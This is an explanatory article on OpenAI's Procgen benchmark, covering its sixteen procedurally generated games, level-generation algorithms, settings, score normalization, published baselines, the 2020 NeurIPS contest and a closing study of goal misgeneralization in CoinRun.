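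The games had to be fast. A Procgen game runs at thousands of timesteps per second on one processor core, including rendering. At 2,000 per second, 200M timesteps take about 28 hours. OpenAI says in its notes to the published code that Procgen can run more than four times as fast as Gym Retro, the package behind the *Sonic* benchmark. Each game often has fewer than 300 lines of code of its own, so researchers can alter the games or write new ones. The tradeoff is that they are flat and simple compared with Obstacle Tower.

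Every game has an *easy* and a *hard* mode. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the hard levels as larger, with more objects. Cobbe and colleagues made hard the standard and added easy for researchers with less computing power, since training in easy mode takes about an eighth of the resources. The mode sets the range of levels that the generator produces, and levels vary a lot in difficulty within both modes. Research groups report scores in different modes, which makes their results harder to compare, since a score of 7 in easy *Ninja* doesn't represent the same achievement as a 7 in hard *Ninja*.

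Generators with a lot of freedom sometimes build impossible levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried to make every level solvable but did not guarantee it. They wrote that they believed more than 99% of levels in each game were solvable.

Some Procgen levels can't be solved. In about 7% of *Jumper* levels, the player starts on top of an obstacle or the goal, so the episode ends after one timestep whatever the agent does, almost always with no reward. Even a perfect player would therefore average only a little over 9.3 out of 10. A similar fault affects about 0.5% of *CaveFlyer* levels, and *Miner* occasionally puts a diamond or the exit out of reach.

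OpenAI listed these faults in its notes and chose not to fix them, so that new results would stay comparable with published ones. The *Jumper* fault lowers training and test scores by about the same amount, so it should have little effect on the generalization gap. A set of 500 training levels would contain about 35 broken ones, give or take six, and that variation shifts the gap by roughly one percentage point either way.

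All sixteen games send the agent a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and accept the same 15 actions, each standing for a combination of buttons. Researchers can therefore run the same network and training program on every game. But some of the actions do nothing in some games, and the small picture leaves little room for detail. In the largest levels of *Maze*, each cell is only about two and a half pixels wide.

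Under the remaining criteria, the games mostly test whether an agent can recognize the important objects and press the right buttons in time, as many Atari games do. Cobbe and colleagues designed them so that an agent should find rewards without special exploration methods and choose well without remembering earlier frames. In their tests, networks with and without memory scored about the same. The games' design makes a low score easier to interpret, because poor exploration or memory is less likely to be the cause, but a high score is little evidence of either ability.

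### The sixteen games

The table summarizes Cobbe and colleagues' descriptions of the games. The third column lists any older game they name as a model. Every generator chooses the artwork and background, so the last column lists only what else it varies.

| Game | Goal | Older model | What the generator varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoinRun* | Reach the coin at the far right | | Number and type of platform sections, crates, obstacles |
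| *StarPilot* | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | | Types of enemies and obstacles, and when they appear |
| *CaveFlyer* | Fly through caves to a friendly ship | *Asteroids* (steering) | Cave layout, enemies, targets, obstacles, goal |
| *Dodgeball* | Hit every enemy with a ball, then reach a platform | *Berzerk* | Room layout, number and position of enemies |
| *FruitBot* | Collect fruit and avoid other objects | | Barriers and gaps, objects, gates |
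| *Chaser* | Collect all the orbs in a maze | *Ms. Pac-Man* | Maze, positions of stars and enemies |
| *Miner* | Dig out all the diamonds, then leave | *Boulder Dash* | Positions of boulders, diamonds and exit |
| *Jumper* | Find the carrot in an open world | | Cave-like layout, spikes |
| *Leaper* | Cross roads and a river | *Frogger* | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs |
| *Maze* | Find the cheese | | Size and layout of the maze |
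| *BigFish* | Eat smaller fish until you are the biggest | | When and where fish appear |
| *Heist* | Open coloured locks to reach a gem | | Maze, positions of locks and keys |
| *Climber* | Climb platforms and collect all the stars | | Platforms, stars, monsters |
| *Plunder* | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones | | Ship types, timing, positions, wooden obstacles |
| *Ninja* | Jump along ledges to a mushroom | | Platforms, bombs |
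| *BossFight* | Destroy a large enemy ship | | Boss's health, rounds, attack order, meteors |

Two of these, *Miner* and *Leaper*, take their inspiration from the GVG-AI games that Justesen and colleagues had used.

The games reward agents in different ways. In *CoinRun*, *Jumper*, *Leaper*, *Maze* and *Ninja*, the only reward comes from reaching the goal. In *BigFish*, the agent gets a small reward for each fish it eats and a much larger one for outgrowing all the others. In *FruitBot*, about half the objects are fruit, but picking up anything else loses the agent more points than a piece of fruit earns, so an agent that collects everything scores lower than one that collects nothing. In *Plunder*, every shot uses up some of the remaining time, which discourages firing at random.

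The generators also differ in what they vary. In *Maze* a new seed gives a new map, while *BigFish* has no map and the seed determines when and where the other fish arrive. An agent could still memorize a small set of *BigFish* levels, because the same fish arrive at the same moments each time. The level seed also determines how the enemies turn in *Chaser*, although their turns seem random.

Many of the basic constraints on the generators keep levels playable. *Miner* never places an object right next to the player at the start, and *Climber* leaves out any monster that would make a level impossible. In *Leaper*, levels with many lanes of traffic also tend to have wide rivers, so difficulty varies more between levels than it would if the two were chosen independently.

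### How *Maze* builds a level

The *Maze* generator first picks a size, from 3 by 3 up to 25 by 25, with equal odds. It then uses Kruskal's algorithm, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in 1956 as a way of linking points in a network at the lowest total cost. For mazes, a program runs it with the links in random order. O’Reilly's *Kruskal’s (Randomized)* gives the procedure, which in terms of walls is:

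1. Start with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells, and put each cell in a group of its own.
2. Pick a wall at random. If the cells on its two sides belong to different groups, remove the wall and merge the groups. If they already belong to the same group, leave the wall standing.
3. Repeat with the remaining walls until all the cells are in one group.

A maze of nine cells in three rows of three has 12 inner walls, and each cell starts as its own group. Each removal merges two groups, so the program removes exactly eight walls to join all the cells and leaves the other four. If it has already opened a path from the top left cell to the right, then down, then back to the left, the first and last cells of that path are in the same group. The program keeps the wall between them because removing it would create a loop.

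The result is a spanning tree, a network that joins every point without any loops. *How Mazes Work* explains that this is the same as a *perfect maze*, in which exactly one route connects any two cells. Every such maze is solvable wherever the generator puts the mouse and the cheese, so the program does not have to check.

The number of possible mazes grows very quickly with size, from 192 on a grid of 3 by 3 cells to 100,352 on a 4 by 4 grid. Two seeds will sometimes produce the same small maze with different artwork, so a few of the smallest test levels may repeat a layout from training. The chance of a repeat is negligible for large mazes.

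Two other games modify mazes generated by the same algorithm. *Chaser* removes more walls until there are no dead ends, which gives the player a way out when an enemy follows. It also puts its three large stars, which make enemies briefly harmless, in different quarters of the maze. *Heist* adds locks and keys, with constraints that keep the level solvable. For example, a key cannot lie behind the lock it opens.

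*Maze* uses the same range of maze sizes as OpenAI's earlier RandomMazes, but the agent normally sees the whole maze, so it can work out the route from the image without remembering where it has been.

### How *CaveFlyer* builds a level

*CaveFlyer* needs irregular tunnels rather than the straight corridors of a maze, so its generator uses a *cellular automaton*. This is a grid of cells in which, at each step, every cell updates at once according to a rule about its neighbours. Johnson, Yannakakis and Togelius (2010) proposed the method for generating game caves during play because it is simple, efficient and reliable.

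Cobbe and colleagues name the method without giving their settings. *the cellular automaton method for cave generation* (2012) is a tutorial with a typical set. The program begins by making each cell rock with a probability of 45% and leaving it open otherwise, which looks like static on a television. It then applies this rule to all cells at once:

- a rock cell stays rock if at least three of its eight neighbours are rock, and otherwise becomes open;
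- an open cell becomes rock if at least six of its eight neighbours are rock, and otherwise stays open.

A lone rock in an open area disappears, and a small hole in solid rock fills in. In the first step, about 78% of the rock cells stay rock and about 9% of the open cells turn to rock. The program repeats the rule several times, and the scattered rocks merge into solid masses with rounded caverns between them. Only the starting pattern is random, and the level seed determines it.

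Unlike Kruskal's algorithm, this method doesn't guarantee a route between any two open cells. In the tutorial, raising the starting share of rock by five percentage points left many more caverns cut off from each other. According to the tutorial, some game designers add a step that joins them. A generator for a playable game has to join the caverns or put the start and the goal in the same one.

*CaveFlyer*'s generator also removes tunnels that don't lead to the goal. The agent sees only part of the cave, so it would otherwise have to remember which branches were dead ends. Without them, it can mostly follow the passage in front of it. The generator then places the goal, the enemies, the obstacles and the targets that the ship can shoot for extra reward.

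*Jumper* combines the two methods. Its cellular automaton starts from a maze-like pattern instead of random noise, which gives a cave with longer passages. The player is a bunny that can jump again in mid-air and uses small ledges to climb. Long, smooth vertical walls could make a level impossible, so the generator roughens them. It also keeps spikes from appearing side by side, because two in a row might block the way.

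### What changed in CoinRun

Procgen's CoinRun has the same rules as the original, but its picture omits the two small squares that showed the character's speed. OpenAI says this makes the game significantly more difficult. The standard Procgen agents see one picture at a time and have no memory, so they can't work out the speed by comparing pictures.

Cobbe and colleagues chose not to give the agents several recent pictures at once because doing so made only a minimal difference in their tests across the suite. A setting called `paint_vel_info` brings back the squares that show velocity, but it is off by default and works only in some of the games.

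The change means that scores from Procgen's CoinRun can't be compared directly with the percentages from 2018. Procgen's version gives 10 points for the coin, so an average of 8 means that an agent reached it in 80% of attempts. The 2018 agents saw their speed painted as squares in the image, but even with the squares turned back on in Procgen, other differences would remain. The 2018 agents trained for 256M timesteps instead of 200M, and the first version of the CoinRun paper tested them only on levels of the highest difficulty, while Procgen tests agents on the full range of whichever mode they trained in.

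### Exploration and memory variants

The standard games keep exploration and memory easy, but some have variants that do the reverse.

Eight games have an *exploration* variant: *CoinRun*, *CaveFlyer*, *Leaper*, *Jumper*, *Maze*, *Heist*, *Climber* and *Ninja*. For each, Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level by hand, and the agent trains only on that level. Random play almost never reaches the goal, so PPO found no reward to learn from and averaged zero in all eight games after 200M timesteps.

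These variants resemble the hardest Atari games, where the difficulty is finding any reward at all. They do not test generalization, because an agent can solve them by finding the goal and memorizing the route.

The *memory* variants make the worlds larger and hide more of them. Cobbe and colleagues say that six games have a memory variant but list seven: *CoinRun*, *CaveFlyer*, *Dodgeball*, *Miner*, *Jumper*, *Maze* and *Heist*. The first version of the paper has the same mismatch. In its notes to the code, OpenAI says only that some modes exist for some games, which doesn't settle the number.

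The extra game is almost certainly CoinRun. The paper describes changes for the other six games but none for CoinRun. In *Dodgeball*, *Miner*, *Maze* and *Heist*, the agent sees only a small patch around the player instead of the whole level. *CaveFlyer* and *Jumper* already showed only part of the level, and in those the generator stops removing dead ends. The Procgen documentation for EnvPool, a package that runs many copies of a game at once, lists memory versions of the same six games for Procgen release 0.10.7, and none for CoinRun. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* also used those six.

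The larger worlds contain more to collect, so scores from the memory variants need their own scale. The same study calculated the highest possible average score in the memory variant of *Miner* as 46, compared with 20 for the hard mode in the Procgen paper.

There is also an *extreme* mode, which EnvPool lists for *Chaser*, *Dodgeball*, *Leaper* and *StarPilot*.

### Settings that choose the levels

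Three settings determine which levels an agent can play. `distribution_mode` selects the variant of the game: easy, hard, extreme, memory or exploration. `num_levels` sets the number of different levels, and `start_level` sets the lowest seed used to generate them. With `num_levels` at 500 and `start_level` at 0, the levels have seeds 0 to 499, and Cobbe and colleagues trained their agents on these 500 levels.

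Setting `num_levels` to 0 removes the limit on levels, so each episode can use any seed. Researchers use this setting to test agents on new levels and to train them on an unbounded level set. A test could include a training level, but as in CoinRun, this happens too rarely to matter.

| Purpose | `num_levels` | `start_level` | `distribution_mode` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the paper's 500 levels | 500 | 0 | hard |
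| Train on 500 different levels | 500 | 1,000 | hard |
| Train on the smaller set recommended for easy mode | 200 | 0 | easy |
| Test on new levels | 0 | 0 | same as in training |
| Train on the exploration level | no effect | no effect | exploration |

Procgen defaults to hard mode with no limit on levels. A researcher who forgets to set `num_levels` trains on an unbounded set and will find almost no generalization gap, whatever the method. Training and testing have to use the same mode so that a difference in difficulty doesn't add to the gap. According to EnvPool's documentation, exploration mode ignores the chosen number of levels and starting seed, and uses a single hand-picked level.

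OpenAI's published training program can measure both training and test scores in a single run. It divides the work among several processes, and a researcher can reserve some of them, such as every fourth one, to play unrestricted levels while the others train on the fixed set. The agent doesn't learn from the test episodes.

Another setting, `use_sequential_levels`, makes a game's levels run on like those of an Atari game. Normally an episode ends when the agent finishes a level. With this setting on, the episode continues in another level, whose seed the program calculates from the current level's seed. If `num_levels` is 1, every episode follows the same series of levels.

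Other settings simplify the artwork. One replaces the backgrounds with plain black, another limits a game to a single visual theme, and a third draws objects as rectangles of one colour. Researchers can use them to remove most of the scenery that might help an agent recognize a training level, without changing the layout.

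## Procgen's scoring rules and results at release

The Procgen paper, by Cobbe and colleagues, defines two standard tests that use different sets of training levels. The *sample efficiency* protocol measures how much an agent learns from a fixed amount of play. The agent trains and is tested on the full range of levels. The *generalization* protocol measures how well an agent plays new levels after training on only 500 levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode. The test covers the full range of levels in that mode.

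| | Hard mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels, sample efficiency | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Training levels, generalization | 500 | 200 |
| Training length | 200M timesteps | 25M timesteps |
| GPU time, one game | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |
| GPU time, all sixteen games | 384 hours (16 days) | 48 hours (2 days) |
| GPU time, three runs of every game | 1,152 hours (48 days) | 144 hours (6 days) |

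The totals assume that one graphics processor (GPU) does the runs one after another. Each game at hard difficulty also needs about 60 hours of CPU time.

Cobbe and colleagues call the 200M-timestep training budget arbitrary and say it follows the ALE's precedent. The ALE's budget is 200M frames, however, or about 50M timesteps, so a Procgen agent chooses four times as many actions during training.

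The generalization protocol probably takes a little more compute than the table indicates. The commands for it in *train-procgen*, OpenAI's training code for the paper, start eight processes instead of four and reserve half of them for testing.

### Normalized return

The games pay out on different scales. The best possible score is 10 in *Ninja* and 40 in *BigFish*, so an average of raw scores would depend mostly on a few games. Cobbe and colleagues rescale each score before averaging:

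*normalized return = (R − R<sub>min</sub>) / (R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>)*

*R* is the agent's average score in a game, and the other two numbers are constants for that game and mode.

To find *R<sub>min</sub>*, the researchers trained a policy with its observations masked out. Such a policy can learn which buttons tend to earn reward, but it can't react to anything on the screen.

*R<sub>max</sub>* is the practical maximum score in each game. In eleven games it follows from the rules. For *CaveFlyer*, *Chaser* and *Climber*, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the most an agent could earn in each. *StarPilot* and *FruitBot* have theoretical limits that no player would reach, so the researchers used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion timesteps, 40 times the standard length, with batches eight times the standard size. They judged these agents very close to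 optimal.

| Game | Hard mode, *R<sub>min</sub>* to *R<sub>max</sub>* | Easy mode, *R<sub>min</sub>* to *R<sub>max</sub>* |
|---|---|---|
| *BigFish* | 0 to 40 | 1 to 40 |
| *BossFight* | 0.5 to 13 | 0.5 to 13 |
| *CaveFlyer* | 2 to 13.4 | 3.5 to 12 |
| *Chaser* | 0.5 to 14.2 | 0.5 to 13 |
| *Climber* | 1 to 12.6 | 2 to 12.6 |
| *CoinRun* | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| *Dodgeball* | 1.5 to 19 | 1.5 to 19 |
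| *FruitBot* | −0.5 to 27.2 | −1.5 to 32.4 |
| *Heist* | 2 to 10 | 3.5 to 10 |
| *Jumper* | 1 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| *Leaper* | 1.5 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| *Maze* | 4 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| *Miner* | 1.5 to 20 | 1.5 to 13 |
| *Ninja* | 2 to 10 | 3.5 to 10 |
| *Plunder* | 3 to 30 | 4.5 to 30 |
| *StarPilot* | 1.5 to 35 | 2.5 to 64 |

The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so an agent that reaches it in 80% of its attempts averages 8 points. Its normalized return is (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6, or 60% of the way from blind play to perfect play. The *R<sub>min</sub>* of 5 means that a policy that can't see the game reaches the coin in about half of its attempts, probably by running right and jumping often.

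A normalized return of zero corresponds to *R<sub>min</sub>*, the score of an agent trained without seeing the level. Keshari found that random button presses score below *R<sub>min</sub>* in most of the eight games he tried. In easy CoinRun they average 3.28 points, a normalized return of −0.34. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly describes zero as the score of random play.

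FruitBot's hard *R<sub>min</sub>* is −0.5, both in OpenAI's own copy of the paper and in the table that Trumpp and colleagues reprint. It is easy to miscopy as 5 by dropping the minus sign and decimal point, which would lower the normalized return for a score of 20 from 0.74 to 0.68.

The scale's upper end is also approximate. An agent that played StarPilot or FruitBot better than OpenAI's long-trained PPO agent would score above 1. In Jumper's hard mode, even perfect play would score only about 0.92 because of the broken levels.

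Cobbe and colleagues report the mean score over the sixteen games. They prefer it to the median because they designed the games to be about equally difficult and so didn't expect a few extreme scores to distort the mean.

### How many training levels each game needs

For the largest experiment in the paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 levels of each of the 16 games. They did four runs per set, for a total of 448 agents. Each agent takes 24 hours to train on one GPU, so training them all on one GPU would take more than a year. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that other researchers use a single set of 500 levels because repeating the full experiment would be impractical.

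Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of training levels in almost every game. In many games, the training score rose again once the set passed a certain size, which the researchers attribute to the same implicit curriculum they had seen in CoinRun-Platforms.

OpenAI said in its announcement that agents needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels in every game "before they can generalize to new levels", and on as many as 10,000 in some games to close the generalization gap. Test scores begin to climb well above those from a small training set somewhere around 500 to 1,000 levels, but they may not catch up with training scores until 10,000. Similarly, in the original CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN solved most new levels after training on 500, but its score on hard levels kept rising until the training set had about 8,000.

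The lower threshold is imprecise because OpenAI didn't say what score counts as generalizing and tested no training set between 300 and 1,000 levels. The paper more cautiously describes 500 levels as "near the region where generalization begins to take effect".

Taken literally, the announcement's wording is too strong, at least for easy mode. Keshari's PPO agents trained on 200 easy levels and averaged 18.35 points on new levels of StarPilot, where random play averages 1.67. In FruitBot they averaged 22.89, compared with −2.66 for random play.

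A training set near the lower threshold is useful for comparing methods. With 100 levels, most methods would probably fail on new ones, and with 10,000, even ordinary PPO would show little or no gap. AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, said it chose 200 easy levels for its Procgen contest because that number makes the gap in many games neither too large nor too small.

### The 500-level baseline

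Cobbe and colleagues trained three PPO agents on 500 hard levels of each game to give other researchers a reference point. The agents overfit a lot in most games, and in some of the others they played badly on all levels.

The researchers published the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. The scale on their chart of mean normalized return ends at 0.5, so the agents got on average only about halfway from blind play to the maximum, even on levels they had practised for 200M timesteps. They did worse on new levels.

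OpenAI's PPO implementation also achieved competitive scores on the ALE with the settings OpenAI had tuned for Procgen, so it was not unusually weak. In those Atari runs, it received four frames at a time and played without sticky actions.

Adding an LSTM made a clear difference in only a few games. It improved performance in *Jumper*, perhaps because finding the carrot takes longer-term navigation, but training with it was unstable in *Leaper* and *Ninja*.

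### Playing the same levels in the same order

In those experiments, every episode used a level drawn at random from the training set. To imitate Atari games, where the levels always come in the same order, Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of easy levels. Each episode began on the first level, moved to the next level after each success, and ended at the first failure. The test kept these rules but drew the levels at random.

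In most games the agents learned to play the first several levels competently. On random sequences of levels they did so badly that the researchers concluded the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

Agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, according to the paper. CoinRun looks like an exception, because its chart's scale runs to 1,200 points, which would be 120 coins. In the other games, agents were in effect training on about 20 levels, and they played the earliest ones far more often than the rest. That is much less variety than in the smallest training set from the previous experiment, which already led to strong overfitting.

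The way an episode ends also makes small amounts of skill hard to see. If an agent has the same chance *p* of finishing any level, the average number it finishes before failing is:

*levels finished per episode = p / (1 − p)*

An agent with a 95% chance of finishing each level finishes 19 levels per episode on average, and one with a 50% chance finishes one. Raising the chance on new levels from 50% to 60% adds only half a level per episode, which would hardly show on a chart scaled to fit the training scores. The agents may therefore have learned a little more than the curves suggest, though clearly far less than their training scores implied.

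The researchers say the setup only "approximately mimics" Atari training. It copies the fixed start, the fixed order, and the need to get through early levels to reach later ones. But each new Procgen level can bring a new layout, artwork and background, while many Atari games reuse much of the same screen from one level to the next. In *Space Invaders*, for instance, each wave has much the same formation, so something learned on the first wave is likely to help on the second, even if the agent has partly memorized it. Most Atari games also allow several lives.

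Tests on altered Atari games suggest a less severe problem. In experiments by Blüml and colleagues, IMPALA's average on the altered games stayed above that of expert human players. The alterations left most of each game unchanged, so they were an easier test than a sequence of entirely new levels. The Procgen experiment is good evidence that an agent's score can rise on a fixed sequence of levels while it almost completely fails to generalize, but it doesn't show that Atari agents have failed that badly.

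The exploration variants use a single hard level per game, and PPO scored zero on all eight. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that more varied levels can make exploration easier, probably because an agent training on many levels will sometimes get an easy one.

### Wider networks

The next experiment compared four networks under both protocols, with three runs each. One was Nature-CNN, and the others were versions of IMPALA-CNN with one, two and four times the usual number of channels, or pattern detectors, in each layer.

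The wider networks were better at learning from unlimited levels and at playing new levels after training on 500. The advantage was fairly consistent across the games, though its size varied. Nature-CNN "almost completely fails to train", even though it had scored 77% on hard new levels in the original CoinRun.

The researchers changed only the learning rate between networks. Nature-CNN used the same rate as the smallest IMPALA-CNN, and the wider networks used lower ones. They also searched over other hyperparameters, including the batch size, and found no obvious gains. Nature-CNN might do somewhat better with its own settings, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain its near-total failure.

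Cobbe and colleagues estimate that multiplying the channels by *k* multiplies the number of parameters by about *k*<sup>2</sup>, which is too high for the whole network. Trumpp and colleagues count 626,256 parameters in the standard IMPALA-CNN and 1,441,680 in the double-width version, which is 2.3 times as many instead of four. The increase is smaller because about 84% of the standard network's parameters are in one layer after the convolutions, and that layer only doubles in size when the channels double.

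### PPO and Rainbow

Rainbow had done better than PPO on *Sonic* when both trained from scratch, but Cobbe and colleagues found that with its default settings it struggled to learn anything useful on Procgen. They suspected that the varied levels made its updates too noisy, so they ran eight copies of Rainbow in parallel and averaged their updates, which helped greatly.

After those changes, PPO was still much more consistent than Rainbow across the games, though Rainbow did significantly better in several of them. The researchers could not explain why Rainbow was unstable in the others.

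The comparison between PPO and Rainbow doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms, because their discount factors also differed. Rainbow used 0.99 and PPO used 0.999, so a coin 100 timesteps away kept about 37% of its value for Rainbow and 90% for PPO. Cobbe and colleagues compared them only under the sample efficiency protocol, so the results don't show which would generalize better after training on 500 levels.

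Trumpp and colleagues later trained DQN with three of Rainbow's improvements on 200 easy levels of each game, and it scored substantially lower than PPO.

### Scores game by game

Keshari's study reports PPO scores for eight easy games, with agents trained on 200 levels for 8M timesteps. The figures below average six runs per game, half of them with a modified IMPALA-CNN. The training scores are the scores on new levels plus the gaps Keshari reports, and the normalized returns use OpenAI's constants.

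| Game | Random play, new levels | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | Normalized return, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FruitBot* | −2.66 | 24.11 | 22.89 | 0.72 |
| *Miner* | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.39 |
| *StarPilot* | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | 0.26 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.14 |
| *BossFight* | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| *BigFish* | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 0.05 |
| *Dodgeball* | 0.47 | 1.68 | 1.09 | −0.02 |
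| *Heist* | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | −0.10 |

These agents trained for only a third of the recommended 25M timesteps, and Keshari left out the reward rescaling that OpenAI's program uses. He estimates that they did clearly worse in CoinRun and BossFight than OpenAI's agents had at the same point in training. In the study by Garcin and colleagues, which also used 200 levels, ordinary PPO scored 8.7 on new CoinRun levels, a normalized return of 0.74.

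CoinRun has almost no generalization gap here only because the agents had not yet learned to play their training levels well. In *Dodgeball*, the agents did better than random play but slightly worse than a policy trained without observations, so their normalized return is below zero.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

In 2020, AIcrowd and OpenAI ran a Procgen contest for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Contestants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organizers ran it on the sixteen public games and four secret ones, *Caterpillar*, *Gemjourney*, *Hovercraft* and *Safezone*. The code trained a new agent for each game, so the secret games tested whether a method worked on games contestants couldn't tune it for, but not whether an agent could transfer its skill from one game to another.

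Each agent had 8M timesteps and at most two hours on one GPU. It trained on 200 levels in the generalization track and on an unbounded set of levels in the sample efficiency track. The organizers told a contestant, the_raven_chaser, that the test levels would come from easy mode.

Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that 545 people registered and the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions. The ten best teams went through a final evaluation on all twenty games. The table gives normalized returns on 1,000 random levels per game for four of the teams and the organizers' baseline.

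| Entry | Based on | 200 training levels | Unbounded training levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 | 0.141 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 | 0.290 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 | 0.322 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.169 |

TRI, a team from the Toyota Research Institute, won both tracks. Its score in the generalization track was three times the baseline's, but the difference between its two scores, about 0.16, was almost the same as the baseline's. Both scores come from new levels after the same amount of practice, so the difference shows roughly how much an agent lost by having only 200 levels to learn from. The comparison is rough because teams could submit different code for each track.

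The two tracks also ranked methods differently, with Joao Schapke coming second in sample efficiency and eighth in generalization. His method and three_thirds's both store earlier play and learn from it repeatedly, which may encourage memorization when all of that play comes from 200 levels. This can't be the whole explanation, since a third team, zero, used the same kind of method and lost only 0.173.

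TRI used Phasic Policy Gradient, a successor to PPO by several of the same OpenAI researchers. It mostly separates training the policy from training the estimates of future reward, so the program can learn more from the same play. TRI also augmented the data by randomly shifting the picture. MSRL, which came second in generalization, kept ordinary PPO but enlarged the network, tuned the hyperparameters and added L2 regularization. It found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout. L2 regularization has also worked well in other studies.

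AIcrowd promised in its rules to average scores over three training runs, but the final ranking used each team's best run of the three, so the published scores are slightly inflated.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Easy mode, with 200 training levels and 25M timesteps, became the usual choice for studies of generalization. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced a way to choose training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them, found 25M timesteps enough to show differences between methods. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most earlier studies had focused on easy mode. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the first 200 easy levels for training and starts its test at seed 200 so that the two sets don't overlap.

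Research groups report Procgen scores differently, so there is no single record. Many leave out OpenAI's constants and divide each score by PPO's score in that game, as *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. On that scale, raising a CoinRun score from 8 to 9 is a 12.5% improvement, while with OpenAI's constants it raises the normalized return from 0.6 to 0.8. Games where PPO does badly can also have too much influence on the average. A method that scored four times as much as PPO in BigFish and the same in the other fifteen games would average 119% of PPO's score, which looks like a broad improvement.

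Some Procgen scores don't measure generalization. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains and tests on the same 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard. Other papers change the hard-mode protocol. Trumpp and colleagues train on 1,000 levels for 100M timesteps, while OpenAI's paper used 500 levels and 200M timesteps.

How an agent chooses its actions during a test can greatly change its score. Keshari checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on new levels. All eleven let their PPO-style agents draw actions according to the policy's probabilities, but in nine the programmers never set this explicitly. Keshari's *Miner* agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they drew actions this way and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is about half of what random play earns. Six of the eleven projects, including OpenAI's, also report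 a running average of test episodes collected during training, so their results cover several versions of the policy, not just the final one.

Despite these differences, single studies show clear signs of progress. Trumpp and colleagues changed one step in IMPALA-CNN. The original network passes on every value from its final layer of pattern detectors, which preserves where in the picture each pattern appeared. Their version, Impoola-CNN, passes on only the average of each detector's values, which removes most of the information about position. In easy mode, their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters.

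At double width, the two networks scored almost the same on their easy training levels, so most of the gain came from better generalization. The improvement was largest in games where the picture does not follow the player. In those games, an enemy can appear anywhere on the screen, and a network that has learned to respond to it in one position may fail when it appears elsewhere. The contestant ttom had already used a similar averaging step in the 2020 competition and reported that it improved performance and removed many parameters.

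Ordinary PPO still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Keshari also trained agents for 25M timesteps in three games, running more copies of each game in parallel, and their mean normalized return on new levels was 0.33. In *Heist*, where an agent earns 10 points for reaching the gem and nothing otherwise, the trained agents solved about 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones, compared with 32% for random play.

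## What a split by level seed does not test

When one generator builds both the training levels and the test levels, anything it never changes is the same in both. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so "touch the coin" and "run right to the end" earn the same reward on every level. The generalization gap is no larger for an agent that has only learned to run right than for one that looks for the coin. Adding training levels doesn't help, no matter how many, because the generator never puts the coin anywhere else.

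Researchers call such test levels *in distribution*, and levels from a changed generator *out of distribution*. The standard Procgen tests use only in-distribution levels.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested which rule agents learn. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 hard levels of Procgen's CoinRun for 200M timesteps, enough levels that an ordinary test on new seeds should show little or no generalization gap. They then changed the game's code to put the coin at a random place within the player's reach, and tested the agents without further training.

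The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it by comparing the agent's play with the best play for two rewards. Here *R* is the intended reward, for touching the coin, and *R′* is an unintended one, for reaching the right-hand end:

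*training levels: agent's play ≈ best play for R ≈ best play for R′*

*moved-coin levels: agent's play ≈ best play for R′, but not for R*

Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to narrow down what the agents had learned. They first compared PPO's estimate of future reward on 950 pictures from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference to it. They also built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. So it had not learned to head for the wall, although that would also have worked in training. In an online post about the work, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as a rule about the agent's actions,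 with no simple counterpart in what it sees.

The researchers then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers published the rates only as a chart. A commenter on an early online version estimated that goal misgeneralization fell by about a factor of three at 2%, and noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share grew.

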